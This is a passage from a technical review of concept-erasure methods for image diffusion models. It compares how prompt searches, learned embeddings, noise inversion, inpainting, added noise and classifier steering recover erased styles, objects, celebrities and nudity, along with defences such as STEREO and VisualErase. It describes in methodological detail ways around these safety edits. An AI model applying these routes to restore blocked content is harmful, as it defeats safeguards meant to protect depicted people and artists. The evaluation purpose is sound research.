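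Zhang and colleagues got a better trade-off by training the text encoder instead of the denoiser. The recovery rate for nudity was 21 percent, with an FID of 19.3. For Van Gogh's style, the rate was 2 percent, compared with 36 for ESD, and the FID was 17.0. For churches, it was 6 percent, compared with 60 for ESD, and the FID was 18.1. The trained encoder also works in other models, though less reliably the more they differ from the original. The nudity recovery rate was 16 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 61 percent, down from 90, in DreamShaper, a customised model.

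Being able to swap the text encoder is also a weakness, because the denoiser is unedited and the original encoder is public. Anyone with the weights can restore the original model by putting that encoder back, without searching for other words or embeddings.

STEREO, which Srivatsan and colleagues published in 2025, searches for embeddings that restore the concept before making the final edit. Its first stage alternates between finding such an embedding and erasing it, so each new search has to get around all the earlier edits. The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept once, using the collected embeddings together with anchor concepts that help preserve the rest of the model. Because this stage starts from the original model, damage from the earlier edits doesn't accumulate in the released weights.

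Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that the usual erasure target is also at fault. They treat related words as a cluster and suggest that a concept's name may lie far from the cluster's centre. When they erased one word for nudity with ESD, the model's prediction changed considerably for one close synonym but little for three looser ones. AEGIS therefore looks for a better target as well as a better adversarial prompt. In each round, it does the following:

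1. It adjusts an embedding c′ so that the original model's prediction for c′ comes closer both to its prediction for the concept's name and to the edited model's current prediction for that name.
2. It adjusts an adversarial prompt c*, much as AdvUnlearn does.
3. It trains the edited model's prediction for c* towards ε*(∅) − η[ε*(c′) − ε*(∅)]. This is ESD's target with c′ in place of the name.
4. It limits how far the weights drift from their original values.

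The last part of AEGIS doesn't need a set of pictures or prompts to preserve. If an erasing step would move the weights further from the original model's, AEGIS removes some or all of the part of the step that points directly away from them. Suppose two weights have moved by (2, 0) since training began, and the next step is (0.3, 0.4). With the full correction, only (0, 0.4) remains. The correction starts at zero and grows during training so that it doesn't block the erasure early on.

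The new target, c′, makes the largest difference. In the nudity test, removing it raised AEGIS's recovery rate under UnlearnDiffAtk from 8 to 52 percent. Removing the correction to the steps raised the rate from 8 to 26 percent and worsened FID from 17.4 to 19.8.

The next table compares the methods on Van Gogh's style. P4D, another prompt search, looks for prompts that make the erased model's prediction match the original model's. The row for AdvUnlearn's text encoder comes from the AdvUnlearn paper, and the other rows come from Li and colleagues.

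| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | 36% | 62% | 42% | 18.71 |
| AdvUnlearn, denoiser | 38% | 58% | 30% | 19.42 |
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 2% | – | – | 16.96 |
| STEREO | 30% | 48% | 24% | 20.42 |
| AEGIS | 12% | 36% | 10% | 17.25 |

AEGIS does best among the methods that edit the denoiser, and its FID is close to the original model's. But Li and colleagues compared it with the weaker version of AdvUnlearn, because that version, like the other methods, edits the denoiser. This is a fair test of training methods, though a developer choosing what to release would also want results for the stronger version. AEGIS did worse on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the three recovery rates for Van Gogh were 28, 40 and 22 percent.

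The rates also vary between studies. P4D recovered the style from ESD's Van Gogh model for 30 percent of prompts in the UnlearnDiffAtk study and 62 percent in the AEGIS study. That gap is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring rows.

### Why one search doesn't bound the next

Let L(e) be the loss that a search tries to minimise, where a low value means that the text input e brings the concept back. If a set of inputs A lies inside a larger set B, then

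min over B of L(e) ≤ min over A of L(e)

A defence that keeps the minimum high over A therefore doesn't guarantee a high minimum over B. Strings of real tokens produce only some of the possible sequences of word embeddings, and the text encoder's outputs for all those possible sequences are only some of the vectors that the denoiser can accept.

Tests of AdvUnlearn show how much difference the larger set can make. Zhang and colleagues tested its text-encoder version with UnlearnDiffAtk, which is limited to real tokens, and with Pham and colleagues' learned embeddings.

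| Erased concept | Real tokens | Learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 2% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 48% |
| Tench (a fish) | 4% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 44% |

For the reasons given above, some of the results in the right-hand column may reflect teaching the model the concept rather than recovering it. Even so, a developer who reported only the 2 percent figure would have missed a route that works for more than a quarter of the Van Gogh prompts.

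The search used during training also worked with continuous embeddings, but it looked for a prefix to the concept's name that would make the model's prediction match the original model's, whereas textual inversion learns a new word from pictures. Even in the same space, a search that starts elsewhere or minimises a different loss can find inputs that the training never reached. These searches also take small steps over a complicated loss surface, so a failed search doesn't show that the set of inputs it was searching is safe.

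In an appendix, Pham and colleagues describe the problem in terms of probability. Erasers lower p(x | y), the probability of a picture x of the concept, for certain text inputs y. A developer would rather lower p(x), the probability across all inputs, but can't calculate it, so Pham and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible substitute. However, the strange prompts that an adversarial search finds are hardly ever used, so making them safe could leave p(x) almost unchanged, along with the empty-prompt branch that learned it. Even STEREO, which searches through embeddings, still fails against inversion that uses no text.

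## The empty prompt and the starting noise

A prompt search varies the words and samples the starting noise at random. An auditor can instead fix the prompt, or leave it empty, and search for starting noise that makes the erased model generate the concept. Most erasure methods do little to prevent this, because their losses train only the predictions the model makes when given a prompt.

Starting noise that produces the erased concept is easy to find because, in the ideal case, deterministic sampling is invertible, so every picture has some starting noise in every model. The auditor also has to show that the result depends on something the model learned about the concept. Researchers have made this test stricter over time, and the early results now look weaker.

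### How typical is the noise?

Rusanovsky and colleagues used the erased model to invert pictures of the erased concept into starting noise, then generated a new picture from each noise. They gave the model each picture's caption during inversion. They measured how closely the new picture matched the original and how typical the noise was of a random draw. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and the tench), though not every method on every concept.

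To judge the noise, they use its negative log-likelihood under the standard Gaussian. For an array z of k numbers, this is

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log 2π + ½‖z‖²

so it depends only on the array's length, ‖z‖. With 16,384 numbers, the typical length of 128 gives a value of about 23,250. A lower value isn't better. An array of zeros has the lowest value possible, about 15,060, but it produces a poor picture, because the model has almost never started from anything like it. The useful question is how far the values for a set of pictures lie from the values for real Gaussian noise.

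Rusanovsky and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance (EMD), which is the least work needed to reshape one histogram into another. They divide the result for the concept by the result for ordinary photographs:

relative distance = EMD(concept, Gaussian) / EMD(ordinary photographs, Gaussian)

A value of 1 means that pictures of the concept need noise no more unusual than ordinary photographs do. A good eraser should give a high value, and the paper's illustration of a well-erased concept has a value of 43. The best result in the experiment was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD (the detailed results give 2.43). The redrawn pictures were also close to the originals, so Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the concepts had not been erased from the models.

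But the paper also reports scores for the original model, and these are nearly the same.

| Concept | Detector finds it in redrawn pictures: original / erased models | Relative distance: original / erased models |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 88% / 88% | 1.76 / 1.18–1.77 |
| Church | 96% / 96% | 2.06 / 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 96% / 94–98% | 2.17 / 1.77–2.43 |
| Garbage truck | 82% / 80–86% | 1.98 / 1.05–1.98 |
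| Tench | 78% / 76–78% | 0.52 / 0.42–1.03 |
| Nudity | 100% / 100% | 1.37 / 0.54–1.45 |

Parachutes score 2.17 before any erasure, so ESD added only about 0.3. In the original model, the starting noise for tench pictures is more typical than for ordinary photographs, and for garbage trucks it is less typical, so these differences don't come from erasure. The table could mean either that the erasers left the models' knowledge of all six concepts almost intact, or that the test hardly responds to that knowledge.

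An edit can also lower the ratio by damaging the whole model, so a low value doesn't always mean weak erasure. Two unlearning methods, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, had the lowest values for nudity, 0.54 and 0.80, but their edits had raised the denominator by disturbing the whole model. Even ordinary photographs needed noise 12 to 14 times as far from the Gaussian as in the original model.

Rusanovsky and colleagues then looked for several seeds for the same picture. They started from unrelated photographs, adjusted each one's latent until it decoded to the target picture, and then inverted the result. For five pictures of each concept, they found at least ten seeds per picture. In one Van Gogh example, the average cosine distance between the seeds was 0.58, compared with about 1 for unrelated random arrays. For Van Gogh, these seeds were less typical, with a relative distance of 6.57 after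 ESD, but the original model's value was also high, at 4.89.

They considered whether inversion might be too powerful. In a model with churches erased, they cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the scrambled picture. The model redrew it poorly, and the noise was less typical, with reported likelihoods that correspond to a length of about 133, compared with 126 for the intact church. The test can therefore reject some pictures, but a scrambled picture is an extreme case. A Van Gogh painting has the same kinds of edges, surfaces and shading as other pictures, so a model could plausibly redraw one even if it retained nothing about him.

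### Inversion without a caption

*TINA*, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, uses an empty prompt in both directions. This makes the two predictions in the guidance formula identical, so their difference is zero and the guidance strength has no effect. The probe therefore tests only the empty-prompt branch.

The empty prompt makes accurate inversion harder. Rearranging one DDIM step gives

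z_t = a_t · z_{t−1} + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

where a_t = √(ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}) and b_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − a_t√(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}). Plain inversion uses the prediction at z_{t−1} instead, and Xiang and colleagues found that its errors build up badly without a caption to steady the predictions. The redrawn pictures kept the layout of a Van Gogh but lost much of the brushwork.

TINA treats each step as a fixed-point problem, which means looking for a value that the right-hand side maps to itself. It starts from the plain estimate and adjusts z_t to reduce

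‖a_t · z_{t−1} + b_t · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) − z_t‖²

Suppose the latent is a single number, with z_{t−1} = 1, a_t = 0.98 and b_t = 0.1, and the network always predicts twice its input. Plain inversion gives 0.98 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.18. The exact answer solves z = 0.98 + 0.2z, which is 1.225. A sampling step back from 1.225 gives exactly 1, but a step back from 1.18 gives 0.963, an error of almost 4 percent in one step of a long run.

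With this correction, TINA recovered tenches erased with ESD in 70 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent when the researchers cut the correction short and 30 percent for plain inversion with a caption. They attribute the 30 percent figure to the erased model resisting the caption. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rusanovsky and colleagues also used captions, with a more careful inversion method, and a detector found the tench in 78 percent of the pictures they redrew with an ESD model.

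TINA also recovered Van Gogh's style in 70 to 80 percent of cases for seven of the eight erasers in the style test. For STEREO, it succeeded in only 44 percent of cases, and many redrawn pictures kept the composition but lost the painter's colours and brushwork. Xiang and colleagues concluded that erasers cut the link between words and pictures and leave the visual knowledge in place.

### A network that has learned nothing

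Testing that conclusion requires a comparison with a network that can't have the knowledge. *TINA+*, a follow-up by Xiang and colleagues from August 2026, replaced the trained denoiser with a randomly initialised one and ran the same probe. A detector recognised Van Gogh's style in 60 percent of the redrawn pictures and the right celebrity in 88 percent. Even plain inversion with an empty prompt reached 48 and 86 percent.

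The network had not been trained on any pictures, yet it scored higher than the STEREO model on TINA's measure of how well a model retains Van Gogh. Redrawing a picture therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the concept.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a denoiser always predicts zero. The inversion equation reduces to z_t = a_t · z_{t−1}, so the latent shrinks a little at each step. By the end, it is √ᾱ_T times its original size, or about 0.6 percent on Ho and colleagues' schedule. Sampling then reverses the shrinking and recovers the picture perfectly. The latent the auditor found is a faint copy of the picture, which no random draw would plausibly produce.

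Xiang and colleagues saw the same symptom in their untrained network. During inversion, a latent's squared length, which they call its energy, should rise towards that of pure noise, but in this network it fell. TINA+ therefore penalises latents with too little energy. If z_0 is the clean latent and D is the number of values in it, adding Gaussian noise gives an expected energy of

m_t = ᾱ_t‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t)D

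with variance

v_t = 2(1 − ᾱ_t)²D + 4ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_t)‖z_0‖²

The probe calculates how many standard deviations the actual energy is from the expected value, and adds a penalty if it falls too far short:

r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t

penalty = max(0, −r_t − τ)²

where τ is the shortfall that the probe tolerates. By the last step, almost none of the picture should remain, so the expected energy is close to 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 181. A latent that had shrunk to almost nothing would be about 90 standard deviations short.

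TINA+ also starts slightly later in the process, from the target picture with some real random noise mixed in. At the lowest noise levels, the expected spread in energy is so small that tiny numerical errors would look like serious violations. With this change alone, the untrained network still scored 28 percent for Van Gogh and 60 percent for the celebrity. Adding the energy penalty reduced both rates to zero.

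The erased models' rates hardly changed. The table gives recovery rates for Van Gogh's style, with UnlearnDiffAtk, the prompt search, for comparison.

| Network | UnlearnDiffAtk | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 76% |
| ESD | 32% | 70% | 60% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 56% | 72% | 70% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| MACE | 56% | 72% | 72% |
| SPM | 88% | 80% | 74% |
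| RECE | 64% | 74% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 70% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 44% | 46% |
| Untrained network | – | 60% | 0% |

The detector recognises the style in only 76 percent of cases even with the original model, so the rates for most erasers are close to the highest one could expect. AdvUnlearn's result is the least surprising, because its 2 percent under the prompt search matches the version that trains only the text encoder and leaves the denoiser unchanged.

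Erased objects reappeared even more often. Averaged over eight erasers, the recovery rate ranged from 75 percent for the tench to about 90 percent for churches. After STEREO erased three celebrities, five prompt searches recovered none of them, while TINA+ recovered them in 94, 64 and 46 percent of cases. Xiang and colleagues also used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image generator built on a different type of network, and TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

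### What noise of normal size leaves open

The energy penalty rules out the faint-copy trick, and the new control shows that TINA+ needs a trained network. But that network could have learned about pictures in general without learning about Van Gogh. As with learned embeddings, the deciding control is a network trained without any examples of the concept.

In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied a diffusion model trained only on photographs of dogs' faces. With deterministic inversion and sampling, it could still redraw human faces, churches, bedrooms and galaxies.

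The noise behind those pictures was also close to the normal length. Across 1,000 pairs of inverted pictures, the average distance between the two noise arrays was 607 for dogs and 610 for churches. The arrays were almost at right angles, so these distances imply a typical length of about 430 for both, compared with 443 for true Gaussian noise of that dimension. The church noise was, if anything, slightly closer to the Gaussian length. A length test lenient enough to accept the dog noise would therefore accept the church noise too, although the model had never seen a church.

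This comparison is indirect, because the dog model worked on pixels and took no text, but it suggests that a Stable Diffusion model trained without Van Gogh might do well on TINA+. The generator that Ren and colleagues trained on almost no art would be a good model to test.

Length is also a crude description of noise. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier that told the churches' noise from the dogs' noise with 99 percent accuracy. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021) reports that a model trained on faces redrew a horse closely, but that the noise kept traces of the picture and didn't look normally distributed. An auditor could check for such traces as well as length.

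Xiang and colleagues found some evidence inside the models that the knowledge remains. They fed the noise recovered for each of four erased objects into the matching ESD model and plotted the activations from the middle of the network. The activations grouped by object, although the noise arrays didn't. But the researchers ran the analysis only on erased models, and a network with no knowledge of the four objects might produce similar groups, since the dog model's noise carried enough information to separate churches from dogs.

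In ordinary sampling, which starts from random noise, the dog model produced dogs. It could redraw a human face from carefully chosen noise, but it had no tendency to draw one. When Zhu and colleagues moved from deterministic towards stochastic sampling, the redrawn faces gradually turned into dogs.

Even if the noise had a perfectly typical length, we still wouldn't know how probable the concept is, because nearly all random arrays have that length. Zhu estimates that probability separately, by counting leaks in 1,500 ordinary samples from each erased model.

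Failure to redraw a picture may be more informative than success. If most trained networks can redraw most pictures, a low success rate suggests that an edit changed how the network handles pictures of that concept. By this reasoning, STEREO changed something about how the network handles Van Gogh's style, but hardly anything about how it handles the celebrity whom TINA+ recovered in 94 percent of cases.

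### Training both branches

If the empty-prompt branch is the open route, a developer can train that branch too. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, two months after TINA+, uses this defence. The method needs pairs of pictures, each with a source that shows the concept and an edited counterpart that doesn't. For Van Gogh, the researchers took 100 pictures in his style and used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make ten realistic versions of each, with edge and depth maps to keep the layout the same.

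The method adds noise to the source, as in ordinary training, but trains the denoiser to recover the counterpart. Write z_src and z_ref for the two clean latents, and z_t for the noised source. Setting the denoiser's guess at the clean latent equal to z_ref and solving for the noise prediction gives the target:

target = (z_t − √ᾱ_t · z_ref) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

Substituting the usual noising formula for z_t makes it easier to interpret:

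target = ε + √(ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)) · (z_src − z_ref)

The first term is the noise that training added. The second is the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to treat Van Gogh's style as more noise to remove. For example, suppose one number in the latent is 0.8 in the source and 0.5 in the counterpart, with added noise of 0.2 and ᾱ_t = 0.5. The target is then 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 instead of the usual 0.2.

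The factor in front of the difference falls as noise increases, from about 10 when ᾱ_t is 0.99 to 1 when ᾱ_t is 0.5, and is close to zero when almost nothing of the picture remains. The loss therefore gives the most weight to noise levels where the style is already visible, and ESD has few training examples at those levels.

The full loss applies this target to both branches:

L = ½‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − target‖² + ½‖ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) − target‖² + L_keep

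The last term limits collateral damage by keeping the denoiser's prediction on the noised counterpart close to the original model's, sometimes with the caption and sometimes with an empty prompt.

Xiang and colleagues trained versions with different parts of the loss and tested each on Van Gogh's style with TINA+.

| Training | Recovered by TINA+ | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
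| Prompted branch only | 66% | 16.0 | 26.8 |
| Empty-prompt branch only | 2% | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| Both branches | 0% | 22.0 | 26.5 |
| Both branches and L_keep | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| STEREO | 46% | 15.8 | 26.0 |

The comparison is clean because the pictures, the target and the trained layers stay the same. Training the prompted branch alone on realistic counterparts lowers the success rate of inversion by just 10 points, whereas training the empty-prompt branch alone brings it close to zero.

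Erasure also depends on which layers are trained. When Xiang and colleagues applied the full loss only to the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which UCE and RECE also edit, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46 percent of cases. With an empty prompt, these matrices always receive the same few text vectors, so changing the matrices can alter only what those vectors contribute to the picture. Training all the cross-attention weights reduced the rate to 2 percent. Training only self-attention reduced it to zero, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeded in 3 of 50 cases. The final version trains both kinds of attention, and neither probe recovered the style from it.

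TINA+ recovered the celebrity's face 6 percent of the time against the full method, compared with 94 percent against STEREO. Training for the Van Gogh edit took 14 minutes on one graphics card, about half as long as STEREO, not counting the time to make the paired pictures.

### Why the empty-prompt branch affects every picture

Training the empty-prompt branch alone raised FID from 14.0 to 25.3, which may be because guidance amplifies changes to the empty-prompt prediction. If an edit shifts the prompted prediction by δ_c and the empty-prompt prediction by δ_∅, the guided prediction at a guidance scale of 7.5 shifts by 7.5 δ_c − 6.5 δ_∅.

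Suppose the edit shifts the empty-prompt prediction by 0.02 when the model is given a prompt unrelated to painting. If the prompted prediction shifts equally, the two shifts mostly cancel and the guided prediction moves by 0.02. If the prompted prediction doesn't shift at all, the guided prediction moves by −0.13, more than six times as far and in the opposite direction. The edit therefore degrades results for ordinary prompts whenever it shifts the two predictions by different amounts.

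Training both branches towards the same target should bring the shifts closer together, which fits the drop in FID from 25.3 to 22.0. The larger improvement, to 14.7, came with L_keep, which limits changes to both predictions on pictures without the style. CLIP scores barely changed in any version, so the pictures still matched their prompts, and the damage probably affected their general appearance.

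Training only the empty-prompt branch could also backfire when the prompt names Van Gogh, because that branch has a negative weight. The ablation doesn't show whether this happened, because it reports TINA+, FID and CLIP scores but not how often each version produced his style when prompted for it. The full method did so in none of 50 cases.

### How much the zero proves

VisualErase's final Van Gogh model had a recovery rate of zero under all seven probes in the paper, six of which search for prompts or embeddings. No other eraser in the comparison had zero recovery under all seven. The zero for TINA+ means only that its search, within its limits, found no starting noise that leads to the style. Invertibility almost guarantees that such noise exists.

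A plausible mechanical reason is that TINA+ has to follow a Van Gogh through increasing levels of noise, and VisualErase trains the empty-prompt branch to make different predictions on those same noised pictures. The training target is most extreme at low noise, where a small change in the latent may cause a large change in the prediction, so a step-by-step search could easily go off course. A more careful inversion method might still succeed, as TINA did where plain inversion had failed.

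The same group wrote the TINA+ probe and the VisualErase defence, and the defence trains the branch that the probe uses. This makes TINA+ a weaker test of VisualErase than of erasers designed without the probe in mind, although training that branch isn't a flaw in the method, because the branch was open. Xiang and colleagues also don't say whether the pictures in the style test were separate from the 100 source pictures used in training. An independent group could settle much of this with new paintings and a different probe. It could also generate many pictures with an empty prompt and count how many show the style before and after the edit.

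The style test had 50 cases, so 2 percent and 0 percent differ by one picture, and a true success rate of around 5 percent could still produce no successes. The gap between 66 percent and 2 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

Detector errors make the other results harder to interpret. With VisualErase, the highest recovery rate for the celebrity's face was 8 percent, under UnlearnDiffAtk. Xiang and colleagues inspected all eight pictures counted as successes for three of the prompt searches and judged them to be detector errors. They don't report a similar check of the three pictures that gave TINA+ its 6 percent rate.

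Whether VisualErase appears to erase nudity completely depends on the detector. Against it, TINA+ had a recovery rate of 0 percent under a new evaluation that Xiang and colleagues built around a vision-language model, but 19.5 percent under NudeNet, the usual detector. They show that NudeNet flags blurred areas, armour and puppets, so many of its detections are probably wrong. The new evaluation, by contrast, raised no false alarms on the 83 labelled pictures that the researchers used to set its thresholds, but it missed 4 of the 19 real cases. VisualErase did far better than STEREO with either detector, since the recovery rate against STEREO was 47.5 percent under the new evaluation and 97.5 percent under NudeNet.

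## Changed guidance, added noise and partial images

Someone running an image generator can also intervene during sampling by supplying part of a picture, adding randomness between steps or changing the direction of each step. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues ran probes of this kind alongside two searches for text inputs. They used the same erased models for all of them, so readers can compare the routes directly, which is rarely possible across papers.

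The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, erasing ten objects and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier's top prediction was the correct object. According to the paper's appendix, these figures exclude the styles. To measure damage to other concepts, the researchers also used each modified model to generate images of the other 12 concepts.

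| Method | Name | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture after 5 / 10 steps | Added noise | Outside classifier, alone / with noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 42.7% / 62.1% | 21.9% | 45.6% / 75.6% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 37.8% / 54.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% / 73.3% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 32.5% / 36.9% | 27.7% | – | 70.4% |
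| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 36.5% / 45.4% | 13.0% | 33.3% / 36.7% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 2.4% / 6.1% | 11.0% | 30.2% / 35.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.2% / 21.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% / 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% / 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.7% / 4.1% | 52.2% |

The seven methods differ little when the model is prompted with the concept's name, but they differ much more when it is prompted with a learned embedding. The erased concept's rate rises from 4.4 to 71.2 percent under UCE and stays at 0.6 percent under gradient ascent. However, gradient ascent does worst on unrelated concepts, at 52.2 percent compared with 75.0 percent for UCE.

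### Filling a hole in a picture

For the inpainting probe, Lu and colleagues took pictures of each concept from the original model, covered a square in the middle and had the erased model fill it in. A common way to do this with an ordinary diffusion model is to overwrite the visible area at every step:

z_t ← m · z_t + (1 − m) · (√ᾱ_t · z_src + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε)

Here z_src is the latent of the supplied picture, and the mask m is 1 inside the hole and 0 outside. The denoiser receives the whole array, so its output in the hole can depend on the surroundings.

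The classifier recognised the concept in 77.7 percent of the original model's completed pictures and in 61.7 to 69.1 percent of the erased models'. It judged the whole picture, and the hole covers only 19 percent of that, so an object such as a garbage truck is still recognisable with the hole left blank. The high rates for the erased models are therefore weak evidence that the erasure methods failed.

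Lu and colleagues observed that gradient ascent and STEREO put little or nothing meaningful into the hole, yet these methods scored 61.7 and 63.8 percent. A model that never learned the concept would therefore probably score around 60 percent too. The original model scored 16 points higher than gradient ascent and UCE scored 7 points higher, so UCE kept a little under half of the advantage that depends on what goes into the hole.

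The researchers also used CLIP to compare the filled area alone with the concept's name. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. Scoring only the filled area is a better measure, though a model can still raise its score by continuing the colours and lines around the hole. The task-vector model filled in recognisable versions of *The Starry Night*, although learned embeddings seldom recovered concepts that this method had erased. Much of that painting consists of repeated swirls, which a model could continue even if it had retained nothing of the painting itself. A stricter test would hide a detail that the surroundings don't imply and check whether the model puts it back.

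### Finishing what the original model began

In another probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest. Very little of the picture is present at the handover. On Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the image has a weight of about 0.12 after 5 steps and 0.19 after 10, while the noise has a weight of at least 0.98.

Even so, five steps were enough to raise UCE's rate from 4.4 to 42.7 percent. STEREO's rate was 3.2 percent at first, but reached 21.2 percent when it took over after ten steps. *Whispers in the Noise* (2026) proposes that as sampling proceeds, the partly noised picture takes on more of the meaning and the text matters less. An edit that mainly changes how the model responds to a name therefore has less influence after the handover.

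Gradient ascent reached only 3.2 percent after ten steps, so starting from a half-finished picture doesn't guarantee a finished one. General damage can't fully explain this low rate, because the model erased with gradient ascent still drew unrelated concepts recognisably about half the time. But that model can't replace a control that is undamaged and never learned the concept. Such a control might turn a rough layout of a church into a church using what it has learned about walls, windows and roofs. Xiang and colleagues' test of an untrained network showed how much such a control can change the conclusion.

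An auditor could estimate the missing baseline without training a large model from scratch. They could teach a copy of the original model to draw an invented object, have the copy start pictures of it, and have the original finish them. The original has never seen the object, so its success rate would show how much the partial picture contributes. If that rate were around 40 percent, UCE's result after five steps would be weak evidence that UCE left any of the concept in the model.

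The handover is more a diagnostic test than a practical threat, because anyone who has the original model can use it for all 50 steps.

### Adding noise along the way

The probe that adds noise uses the general form of the DDIM step:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε̂ + σ_t · ε

With σ_t at zero, sampling is deterministic. A larger σ_t replaces more of the predicted noise with fresh random noise, ε. Lu and colleagues add more noise than ordinary stochastic sampling does, while keeping the prompt and weights fixed. (This can make the number under the second root negative, so they use its absolute value.) If an edit only diverts the sampling path away from a concept, the extra noise might move the path back toward it.

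For each prompt, the probe makes 24 pictures with different noise settings and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept. Because of this selection, UCE's 21.9 percent doesn't show that extra noise works better than 24 ordinary attempts. If every ordinary picture from UCE had a 4.4 percent chance of showing the concept, 24 of them would include at least one success 66 percent of the time. The true figure would be lower, because some erased objects reappear more often than others, and CLIP might not pick the picture that the classifier recognises.

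The results from ordinary stochastic sampling are more worrying, because a user could switch to it without trying to recover anything. Without any extra noise, it gave rates of 16.9 percent for UCE, 20.4 percent for ESD-x and 13.0 percent for ESD-u. This routine change of sampler made the rates roughly 4 to 13 times as high, unless these figures also come from picking the best of several pictures.

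Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof. They assume that the erased model retains some trace of the concept and conclude that added noise gives the model a nonzero probability of generating it. This conclusion is true but weak because, as with starting noise, it also holds for a model never trained on the concept.

### Steering with an outside classifier

Since avoidance damages only the prompt's influence on sampling, an auditor can try replacing that influence. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on noised latents to estimate D(z_t, t), the probability that a latent contains the concept. At each step, the probe moves the latent in the direction that raises this probability fastest:

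z_t ← z_t + s_t · ∇ log D(z_t, t)

where s_t sets the strength of the push and depends on the noise level. If the edit left the empty-prompt branch alone, the classifier should be able to lead the sampler back to the concept.

Lu and colleagues recovered the concept this way in 45.6 percent of UCE's pictures, and in 75.6 percent when they also added noise. The second figure is close to the original model's rate of 78 percent in the handover test. The corresponding figures for gradient ascent were 3.7 and 4.1 percent. This difference is consistent with UCE relying on avoidance and gradient ascent doing more lasting damage to the concept.

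However, the classifier was trained on pictures of the concept, so it adds information that the erased model may lack. The probe also tries 24 strengths for the push, some of which might produce a recognisable object even from a model never trained on the concept. As with the handover, a useful control would be to train a classifier to recognise an invented object, then use it to steer a model not trained on that object.

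### Whether the labels predict the results

In their last probe, Lu and colleagues tracked what replaces a concept as the erasure gets stronger. At each strength, they prompted for the concept, averaged the CLIP embeddings of the resulting images and measured the distance from the original model's average. With gradient ascent and task vectors, this distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the edit. With both versions of ESD, its growth slowed as the edit got stronger, and the images came to resemble what the model generates without a prompt. Lu and colleagues therefore placed the first two methods closer to destruction and ESD closer to avoidance.

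The two labels match the results of the other probes fairly well. If UCE, RECE and the two versions of ESD count as avoidance, and gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO count as destruction, then all four avoidance methods have higher recovery rates than all three destructive ones on every probe except UnlearnDiffAtk, where RECE has a lower rate than task vectors. Some gaps are small. With added noise, RECE's recovery rate is 13.0 percent, only two points above the rate for task vectors.

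But the two groups also differ in how much they damage unrelated concepts. The avoidance methods all score at least 70 percent on those concepts, and the destructive methods score at most about 60 percent. The labels might therefore only reflect how heavily each method edits the model.

Dividing each recovery rate by the same model's score on unrelated concepts roughly corrects for general damage. For pictures handed over after ten steps, the result is 6 percent for gradient ascent, 10 for task vectors, 40 for STEREO, 52 for ESD-u, 63 for RECE, 77 for ESD-x and 83 for UCE. Gradient ascent and task vectors suppressed the erased concept far more than other concepts, so general damage doesn't fully explain their low recovery rates. STEREO is much closer to ESD-u than to gradient ascent, even though it looked destructive under text searches. The labels seem to describe two ends of a scale, and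 where a method falls on it depends partly on the probe.

Lu and colleagues' preprint also uses results from several probes to sort the methods, so it is somewhat circular to treat agreement between a label and those same results as an independent prediction. A fairer test would label new methods from their training losses and then run the probes.

### Combining several guidance terms

A user can also reach a blocked concept by combining guidance from several prompts. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, start from a formula that extends ordinary guidance:

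ε̂ = ε(∅) + w · Σ_j d_j · g(c_j), with g(c) = ε(c) − ε(∅)

Each d_j is either +1, which adds the influence of prompt c_j, or −1, which subtracts it. For some concepts, these influences are roughly additive, so the guidance for a sports car is close to the guidance for "car" plus the guidance for "fast".

Petsiuk and Saenko describe an edited model's guidance as a mixture:

g(c) = λ(c) · y + (1 − λ(c)) · g*(c)

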